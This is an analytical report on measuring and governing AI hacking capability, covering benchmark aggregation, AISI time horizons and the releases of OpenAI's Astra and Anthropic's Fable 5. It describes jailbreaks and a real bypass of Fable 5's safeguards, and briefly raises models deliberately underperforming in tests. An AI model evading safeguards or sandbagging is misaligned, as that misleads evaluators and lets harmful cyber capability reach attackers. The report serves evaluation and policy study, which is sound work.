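VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled also depends on the label. Its count rose by only 15 between early September and early November, but the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that the dashboard had listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports in May. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, so patching was slow but had not stopped. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these figures.

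Not all of the unpatched reports describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Even when a vulnerability is patched, the patch protects only the people who install it.

### Why discovery counts don't measure harm

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that people find. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). This percentage isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers exploited, because many of the 495 were older.

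Attacks grew more slowly than discoveries, which suggests that discovery counts don't measure harm. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45%, while the number newly listed as exploited rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

Attackers don't exploit AI-discovered flaws at an unusual rate either. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%). By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%). Two cases are too few to show that these flaws attract attackers less than other flaws do.

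More discoveries can even mean less harm. Once Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, attackers could no longer use them against anyone with an up-to-date browser. An attacker using the same model might find just as many flaws and publish none of them.

The low exploitation rate is therefore weak evidence that Mythos-class models are safe to release. Anthropic gave defenders access first, so the figures mostly describe what happened while attackers didn't have the model. They also leave out undetected attacks. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, and Garrity's data for early 2026 ends less than three months after Glasswing began.

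Even when attackers exploit only a small percentage of flaws, the problem can be serious. More than 100 CVEs for OpenEMR, a medical records system, became public in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received CVE numbers on 8 November. Over 23 days, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws, two of them from earlier in the year. Most of the new flaws apparently went unused, but an estimated 100,000 medical providers use the software, and an attacker needs only one flaw that a clinic hasn't patched.

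## Combining conflicting scores into one estimate

In spring 2026, people who followed cyber evaluations disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The two models scored about the same in AISI's first tests, but Mythos Preview did better in later tests, sometimes by a wide margin. In June, Epoch AI combined the public results into one statistical estimate, which favoured Mythos Preview. The size of the lead is less certain than Epoch AI's conclusion suggests.

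### The near-tie in April

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. On expert-level CTF tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The top two models were also close on AISI's corporate network range, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten.

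The near-tie mattered because Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need another six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took the results as a sign that defenders' promised head start was disappearing. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict its model. Wiblin, who had made an explainer video about the model's dangers, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated what it could do.

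The gap between GPT-5.5's 71.4% and Mythos Preview's 68.6% is tiny. AISI averaged five runs per task, and all four percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, or 105 runs per model. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 runs and Mythos Preview in 72.

AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's system card gave 66.7% for GPT-5.5, which put Mythos Preview about six points ahead. Later figures put GPT-5.5 about three points ahead. Each model's own score changed by more than three points between publications, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

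### Why the tests disagreed

Epoch AI found that part of the confusion came from evaluators testing two different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had tested an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on 7 April was much stronger, and the comparison changed once AISI tested a newer checkpoint on its cyber ranges. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal could therefore have been right about the version they had results for.

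Epoch AI also blames saturation. Many of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, and such tests can't show much of a gap even if one exists. For example, Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the AISI tasks one level below expert.

The early checkpoint explains the tie on the expert tasks better than saturation does. Both models scored around 70%, and GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so a better model had plenty of room to score higher.

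The dispute also mixed up finding flaws with exploiting them. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but much of the sceptics' evidence, such as the curl scan and AISLE's test of small models, was about finding flaws. The new benchmarks that favoured Mythos Preview were about exploiting flaws already found. The two sides could therefore both be right, as Epoch AI largely concluded.

The closest thing Epoch AI knew of to an unsaturated discovery test was a private Anthropic benchmark, which also gives credit for exploitation. Mythos 5 triggered a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. All three are Anthropic models, so the scores don't help with the comparison to GPT-5.5.

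Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw was. The reports that curl's maintainers later rejected, and the lower severity ratings that other maintainers gave, cast some doubt on both.

### How the Cyber-ECI works

Epoch AI's combined estimate is called the Cyber-ECI, after its general index of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The June version used about fifteen benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so a simple average would favor models tested on the easier ones.

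Scores from different tests can be combined using a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose model A scores 60% on one test and model B scores 40% on another. We can't tell from these scores alone which model is better. But if model C scores 80% on A's test and 20% on B's, then C did better than A and worse than B, so B is probably the best of the three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once.

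Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With difficulty and slope held fixed, a computer searches for the abilities that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

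The formula is a logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. That is why saturation hides gaps. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4 on a simpler scale where every slope is 1:

| Difficulty of the test | Score at ability 3 | Score at ability 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 4 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |

The difference in ability is the same in both rows. If each test had 100 tasks, chance could easily produce a 3-point gap between two equally good models, but it would almost never produce a 23-point gap.

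The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, but they may not be equally capable.

Combining scores also requires accounting for each benchmark's slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must improve by about 13 index points on the steeper benchmark and about 35 on the shallower one. The steeper benchmark is better at separating similar models, but it saturates sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor* relates this trade-off to how test makers choose questions. A test with a wide range of difficulty covers more models, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at any one level.

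A saturated benchmark has little influence on the Cyber-ECI, because changing a model's estimated ability barely changes its predicted score on that benchmark. The index therefore depends mostly on the few tests that still separate strong models. According to Epoch AI, much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench is an Anthropic benchmark in which models steal simulated money from flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).

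### Seven months ahead, or three

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This means that the best models would have reached its level 7 months later if progress had kept to its earlier pace. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

From this and other evidence, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits. The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the models could be equal, but only if Mythos Preview's estimate is too high and GPT-5.5's is too low, by enough to close the four-month gap between them.

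A rough calculation, assuming the two errors are independent and approximately bell-shaped, gives a 90% interval for the gap from just below zero to about ten months, and a chance of around 90% that Mythos Preview is ahead. That is good evidence that it ranks higher but weak evidence that it is "much better", since the interval also includes a gap of one month.

The real uncertainty about the gap between the two models could be smaller. Both models are measured against the same trend line, so an error in the line would shift both estimates in the same direction and mostly cancel out of the comparison. Epoch AI could account for this by publishing an interval for the gap itself.

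It could also be larger. Epoch AI calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling each model's benchmark scores and refitting its ability. This shows how much the estimate depends on the mix of benchmarks, but it doesn't account for mistakes that affect the scores themselves.

A four-month gap is shorter than the six-month minimum in Anthropic's forecast, although the interval includes six. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. By that measure, another company caught up in about three months, but The Last Ones is a single simulated network.

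### Assumptions behind the index

Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on some benchmarks. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI privately that about 60% to 70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities could lead to code execution with defences off, so the index treats 65% as a perfect score. Mythos Preview's 17.5% then becomes 26.9%, and GPT-5.5's 13.4% becomes 20.6%. The exact ceiling hardly matters because both models score far below any plausible one, and Epoch AI got similar results with every ceiling it considered from 50% up.

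The ceiling matters much more when scores are close to it. For CyberGym, Epoch AI assumed 95%, because about 5% of the flaws have descriptions that are too vague, but it suspected that the true maximum was lower. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on this benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. With a slope of 1, the formula converts that two-point difference into the following gaps in ability:

| Assumed ceiling | Gap in ability |
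|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 86% | 0.67 |

Nobody knows which ceiling is right, so CyberGym can't show whether the gap between these models is small or nearly five times as large.

The benchmarks also count attempts differently. Most use pass@1, but OpenAI's CTF set uses pass@12, its ranges use pass@16 and SCONE-bench uses pass@8. The formula can account for much of this difference by treating a benchmark with a more generous rule as less difficult, since the rule makes it easier for every model. The index still loses some information, because pass@16 hides most gains in reliability.

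The problem is worse when models are tested on the same benchmark under different conditions. SCONE-bench may be an example. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 405 contracts, but Mythos Preview's score of 100% comes from an updated version by Cheng and colleagues that has only 12. All 12 are based on exploits reported since January 2026. If the older models' scores come from the full set, the 100% isn't comparable with them. Cheng and colleagues' new results also cover only Anthropic's models.

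At least one such problem works against Mythos Preview. The index leaves out the model's three completions of AISI's industrial range, which no other model had completed, because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps.

The formula can correct for a developer choosing easy tests, but not for one leaving out the tests on which its model did unusually badly. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only the scores that make their models look good. Its general index reduces this problem by including results from Epoch AI's own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are flattering. The cyber index has results from AISI and academics, but it relies on OpenAI's documents for three benchmarks and on four developers' documents for CyScenarioBench.

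The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability is also false, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it for simplicity and found that it predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Hacking ability also varies by type of task. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview despite its lower total, and the index uses only the total. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

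A single estimate of how many months one model trails another can hide differences between tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Both numbers are correct, and reporting both is more informative than averaging them.

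The *Cyber Weapon Index*, from the US consultancy Booz Allen, averages scores for two kinds of skill, discovering vulnerabilities and progressing through a network intrusion. A model that scored 80 on discovery and 20 on intrusion would get the same overall score as one with 50 on both, though the first would be much more useful to someone searching for bugs. In the spring dispute, separate estimates for discovery and exploitation would have been more useful than any combined one, because the evidence for them was so different.

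### AISI's time horizons

The Cyber-ECI can detect a sudden jump in hacking ability, but Epoch AI warns against using it to measure the long-run growth rate, because Epoch scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. AISI's time horizons are better for that.

A time horizon is the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. AISI assigns each task in its narrow suite the time a human expert would need. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

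In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is dropped.

Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, found about five months for hacking. The research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters and Lyptus both borrowed METR's method, so all these results depend on the assumption that the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty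 for an AI.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin, and the suite could no longer measure how far ahead they were. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, a tester needs tasks that the model often fails. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

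Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability at that length. A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would be able to solve every task in a random set of six about a quarter of the time. For the same reason, the difference between solving six tasks and solving five is almost no evidence of which of the two models is better.

AISI keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens partly so that models fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon. But agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, because tasks that take humans longer also take agents more tokens. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that long.

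For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher token budget. If the same were true of the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months instead of 4.7. A claim about how fast AI hacking is improving therefore needs to state the token budget.

### How to compare two reports

When two evaluations disagree, it is best to check the differences that no calculation can repair before the ones that arithmetic can sometimes fix.

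1. Check that both reports tested the same checkpoint of each model. If they didn't, they may both be right, as with Mythos Preview in April and May.
2. Compare the tasks. A test of finding flaws can't contradict a test of exploiting them, and a test that both models nearly max out can't contradict one that separates them.
3. Compare what the agent received, such as the source code, a description of the flaw, the patch or an input that triggers it.
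4. Find out whether safeguards were on. One model's score with filters on is not comparable with another's score with filters off.
5. Compare the budgets, including time, tokens and the scaffold. METR (2026) offers a useful rule: a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but otherwise the comparison has to take spending into account.
6. Put the scores on the same footing. This means the same pass@k, the same treatment of partial credit and refusals, and the same rule about which flaw counts. Results for each task often make this possible without new runs.
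7. Count the runs and the tasks, and work out how large a gap chance could produce. If the answer is unclear, more runs may help. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise.

Whatever difference is left after these steps is the best available evidence of a difference between the models.

AISI's April tie and the lopsided ExploitBench result fail the first two steps because they involved different checkpoints and different kinds of task, so they don't contradict each other. AISI's May results on The Last Ones are much more comparable, since both models had the same network and the same number of attempts. But chance could easily produce a gap of six completions to three.

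ExploitGym is the best match. Both models attempted the same 898 tasks with the same materials, time limit and scoring, and with their developers' filters off, but each ran in a different scaffold, the one its developer recommended. Two equally capable models would differ by at least 37 successes less than 2% of the time, so the gap is probably real, though the scaffolds may account for part of it. The gap is modest with defences off and proportionally much larger with them on.

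No published pair of results on discovery passes all seven steps. Nobody has given both models the same unexamined code and the same budget, then counted the real flaws each one found.

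## Which evidence should decide a release

A fair comparison can show that one model is better at hacking than another. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what users will be able to get it to do and how much damage they could cause with it. Evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for the others.

| Question | Most useful evidence | Evidence that can mislead |
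|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the ability? | Tests with safeguards off, good tools and a large budget | Scores with filters on |
| Can users obtain it? | Attempts to get around the safeguards of the version being released | Refusal rates on ordinary requests |
| How much harm would follow? | What attackers can already do with other tools, how fast defenders patch, records of real attacks | Benchmark scores, counts of discovered flaws |

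GPT-5.5 had 120 successes on ExploitGym with filters off and none with filters on. The first result is evidence of the model's ability, and the second is evidence of what ordinary users could obtain from it. Neither measures how much harm a criminal could do, which depends on who runs the vulnerable software and whether they have patched it.

Once an open-weight model is released, anyone who can run it has access to nearly everything it can do, and the developer can't take the weights back. Tests done before the release, like the assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, are therefore especially valuable.

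### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI makes release decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy built on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
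- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. While still testing the model, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring all its use as an agent. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for precautions during development, because waiting for proof would leave a possibly dangerous model poorly protected during testing.

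On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Its explanation paraphrased the condition about unknown flaws in many systems. OpenAI described two hardened targets, one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had seen no success against a fully hardened target. Two is not obviously "many", and OpenAI didn't specify a number in the announcement. The published evidence therefore supports a cautious reading of the threshold better than a strict one. But under a strict reading, OpenAI would not have had to add protections until Astra had broken into additional critical software, and waiting for that doesn't seem worth the risk.

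Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public. The Critical rating determined which safeguards Astra needed but did not by itself rule out a release, because the framework allows one if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use Astra's full power. When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, it rated them High, one level below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models.

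The release therefore depended mostly on evidence about access. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders.

Those figures don't cover people who try to trick the model. On a set of prompts written to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no other safeguards running. That average understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also has filters that check the model's output and can ban accounts, so the whole system should do better than the model alone.

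OpenAI tested the whole system too. Previously reported jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards) produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them.

The search is the most informative of these tests because it found gaps in the safeguards, and nobody knows how many remain. In OpenAI's favour, the search had access to the model's private reasoning and to the safeguard policies, so outsiders would probably have had more trouble finding the same gaps.

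### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April although no formal threshold required it to. According to the model's system card, early versions found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on their own, so Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. The risk assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

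Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to its Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how soon the public release came after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the model had not become less capable. The safeguards had changed. They were mainly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

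| Release in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who could use it for advanced cyber work |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | The same partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The public (Fable 5) | Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The public | A small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow |

With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, but those tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

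Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

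Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

This is the right comparison for judging harm, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only provides what a free model already provides. But Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, and AISLE's test of small models suggests that reproducing a finding may be much easier than making it. The retest also covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, not everything the technique might produce. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique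 more than 99% of the time.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's hacking ability is above some threshold. A model above it would succeed on a certain hard test 40% of the time, while a model below it would succeed 2% of the time, through luck, a grading mistake or a badly configured target.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 500 are above the threshold, and 200 of those succeed. Of the 500 below it, ten succeed. If the evaluator knows only that a model succeeded, the chance that it is above the threshold is 200 out of 210, or about 95%. If the evaluator knows only that it failed, the chance is still 300 out of 790, or about 38%.

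Success moved the estimate up by 45 percentage points, and failure moved it down by only 12. The test misses most of the capable models, so failing it isn't very informative. Better elicitation changes that:

| Chance that a model above the threshold succeeds | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 80% | 98% | 17% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

Giving a model better tools and more time in a test makes a failure much more reassuring, but hardly changes what a success means. A test that stopped after a day, for example, would have missed Astra's 29-hour browser attack. This reasoning assumes that the better tools and extra time don't also help models below the threshold pass.

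Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems to. Three independent failures on the 40% test would lower the estimate to about 19%. But if three evaluators all use the same short time limit, and the model fails because of that limit, the second and third failures add almost no evidence.

A capable model can also fail a test because it refuses to do the task. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI's warning level, 80%, falls between the two scores. Cyber evaluators could report the same kind of upper bound. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for, because testers may not notice it.

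The value of a success depends on the assumption that only 2% of the weaker models pass. If contamination or a lenient grader let 20% of them pass, a success would raise the estimate only to 67%. An evaluator should therefore verify a success before announcing it, and work on eliciting the model's full ability before announcing a failure.

How sure a developer needs to be depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose that leaving out safeguards the model needs is ten times as harmful as adding safeguards it doesn't need. The developer should then add them whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. A failure on the 40% test leaves the estimated chance far above 9%, while a failure on the 95% test brings it below. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard follows similar reasoning. The factor of ten is invented, though, and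 people who think restrictions seriously harm defenders would choose a smaller one. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the cutoff would be 50%, and a failure on even the weaker 40% test would justify leaving out the safeguards.

Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry. A working jailbreak proves that there is a gap, while a failed search is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In both kinds of test, a reassuring result takes more effort to establish than an alarming one.

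### Rules for weighing conflicting results

OpenAI's handling of Astra came close to following the rule of acting on the strongest verified result, whoever produced it. OpenAI relied on its own experts' successes even though Irregular had seen none against fully hardened targets. The arithmetic above supports using this rule to decide whether a model has an ability.

The main objection is that false alarms accumulate. If evaluators run 20 independent tests on a model below the threshold, each with a 2% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 33%, so verification has to become stricter as the number of tests grows. OpenAI's own staff verified the Astra results that mattered most.

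Others want to give independent evidence more weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". US agencies and two senators have called for independent testing. But an independent test doesn't necessarily repeat the original one, and Irregular's independent test of Astra did not repeat OpenAI's attack on the browser.

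Requiring replication before a developer adds safeguards would be slow. The strongest outside support for Astra's rating came in December, three months after Astra became public, when two Astra models beat the most difficult range AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Replication is a much better requirement for loosening safeguards, or for accepting a claim that a model lacks an ability, because those decisions depend on tests the model failed.

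OpenAI also followed a third rule, to favour fresh or private tasks, when it built a new version of ExploitBench after Astra's perfect score on the old one. Such tasks guard against mistaking memory for skill, but outsiders often can't check or compare the results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page warns that each lab's scores on CyScenarioBench come from different tasks, although Irregular had told Epoch AI earlier in the year that the scores were comparable. Both statements could be true if the task sets are equally difficult, but a regulator shouldn't base a decision on a small gap between two labs' scores. Fresh tasks also don't make a failure more informative if the agent had poor tools or too little time.

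Giving priority to real-world harm would avoid restricting abilities that attackers already have. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, goes some way towards this. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
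- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Evidence of actual harm arrives after the release, sometimes months or years later. It is useful for adjusting safeguards during a gradual release of a closed model, but it is a poor basis for the first decision about whether to release. It is a worse basis for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if the evidence shows serious harm.

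### What company reports leave unexplained

Company reports often list test results and then state a conclusion without explaining how it follows from them. Astra's system card explains more for biology than for cyber. For biology, OpenAI gives each test an indicative threshold and usually explains where it came from. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. The cyber evaluations have no indicative thresholds. OpenAI reports the scores and the expert-led attacks, then writes that it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold.

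That gap matters little for the conclusion that a model is dangerous, but it matters more for the claim that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI names three disasters it wants to prevent: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. It doesn't publish an estimate of how likely Astra makes any of them, or of how many successful jailbreaks would have been too many, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the launch.

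OpenAI explains that the card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group used the fuller report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the pass mark, since knowing it wouldn't help anyone get past a filter.

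Outsiders can also review material that is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI showed its biological attack scenarios to selected third parties, and cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found, on the hazards of publishing such information. OpenAI could also show selected third parties its full case for releasing a Critical cyber model.

Anthropic now relies less on individual tests as proof that a model is above or below a threshold, and more on an overall assessment of risk. It admits that this involves more subjective judgement, partly because Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective tests. It also found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate what its models can do. The admission is useful, but an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a score and a pass mark.

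### What caution costs defenders

Defenders and attackers often make the same requests. A maintainer with hundreds of unreviewed bug reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could use, and a proof-of-concept exploit is the clearest way to find out. Astra's default safeguards block nearly all of that work. OpenAI warns that they may also stop legitimate tasks unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

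An average across all users may not show how often classifiers interrupt security workers. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every security session and the average could still be below 5%. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

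The export controls cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 entirely. Some US organisations regained it after the government gave approval on 26 June, two weeks after the suspension. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Restrictions on a model are hardest to justify when attackers can use a comparable model without them. Anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro without a company's filters, for example. A developer that restricts a model no better than the open ones mostly slows down the people who follow its rules. This argument against restrictions is weaker for a model as far ahead as Astra appears to be, but it will become stronger as open models catch up.

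Vetted access reduces the cost without opening the model to everyone. OpenAI's results show how much of the defensive work it can restore:

| Type of request to Astra | Completed without Daybreak Blue | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the requests to find, analyse and patch vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. Safety under the programme depends partly on knowing who the user is. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats, so it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that in November the company went on to announce GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch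 vulnerabilities, with stricter guardrails against misuse.

### What governments can test and stop

In the United States, developers still make most release decisions. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes a 30-day window for voluntary review.

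The executive order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, permits or clearance before a model's release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House had finalised the testing framework by 4 August.

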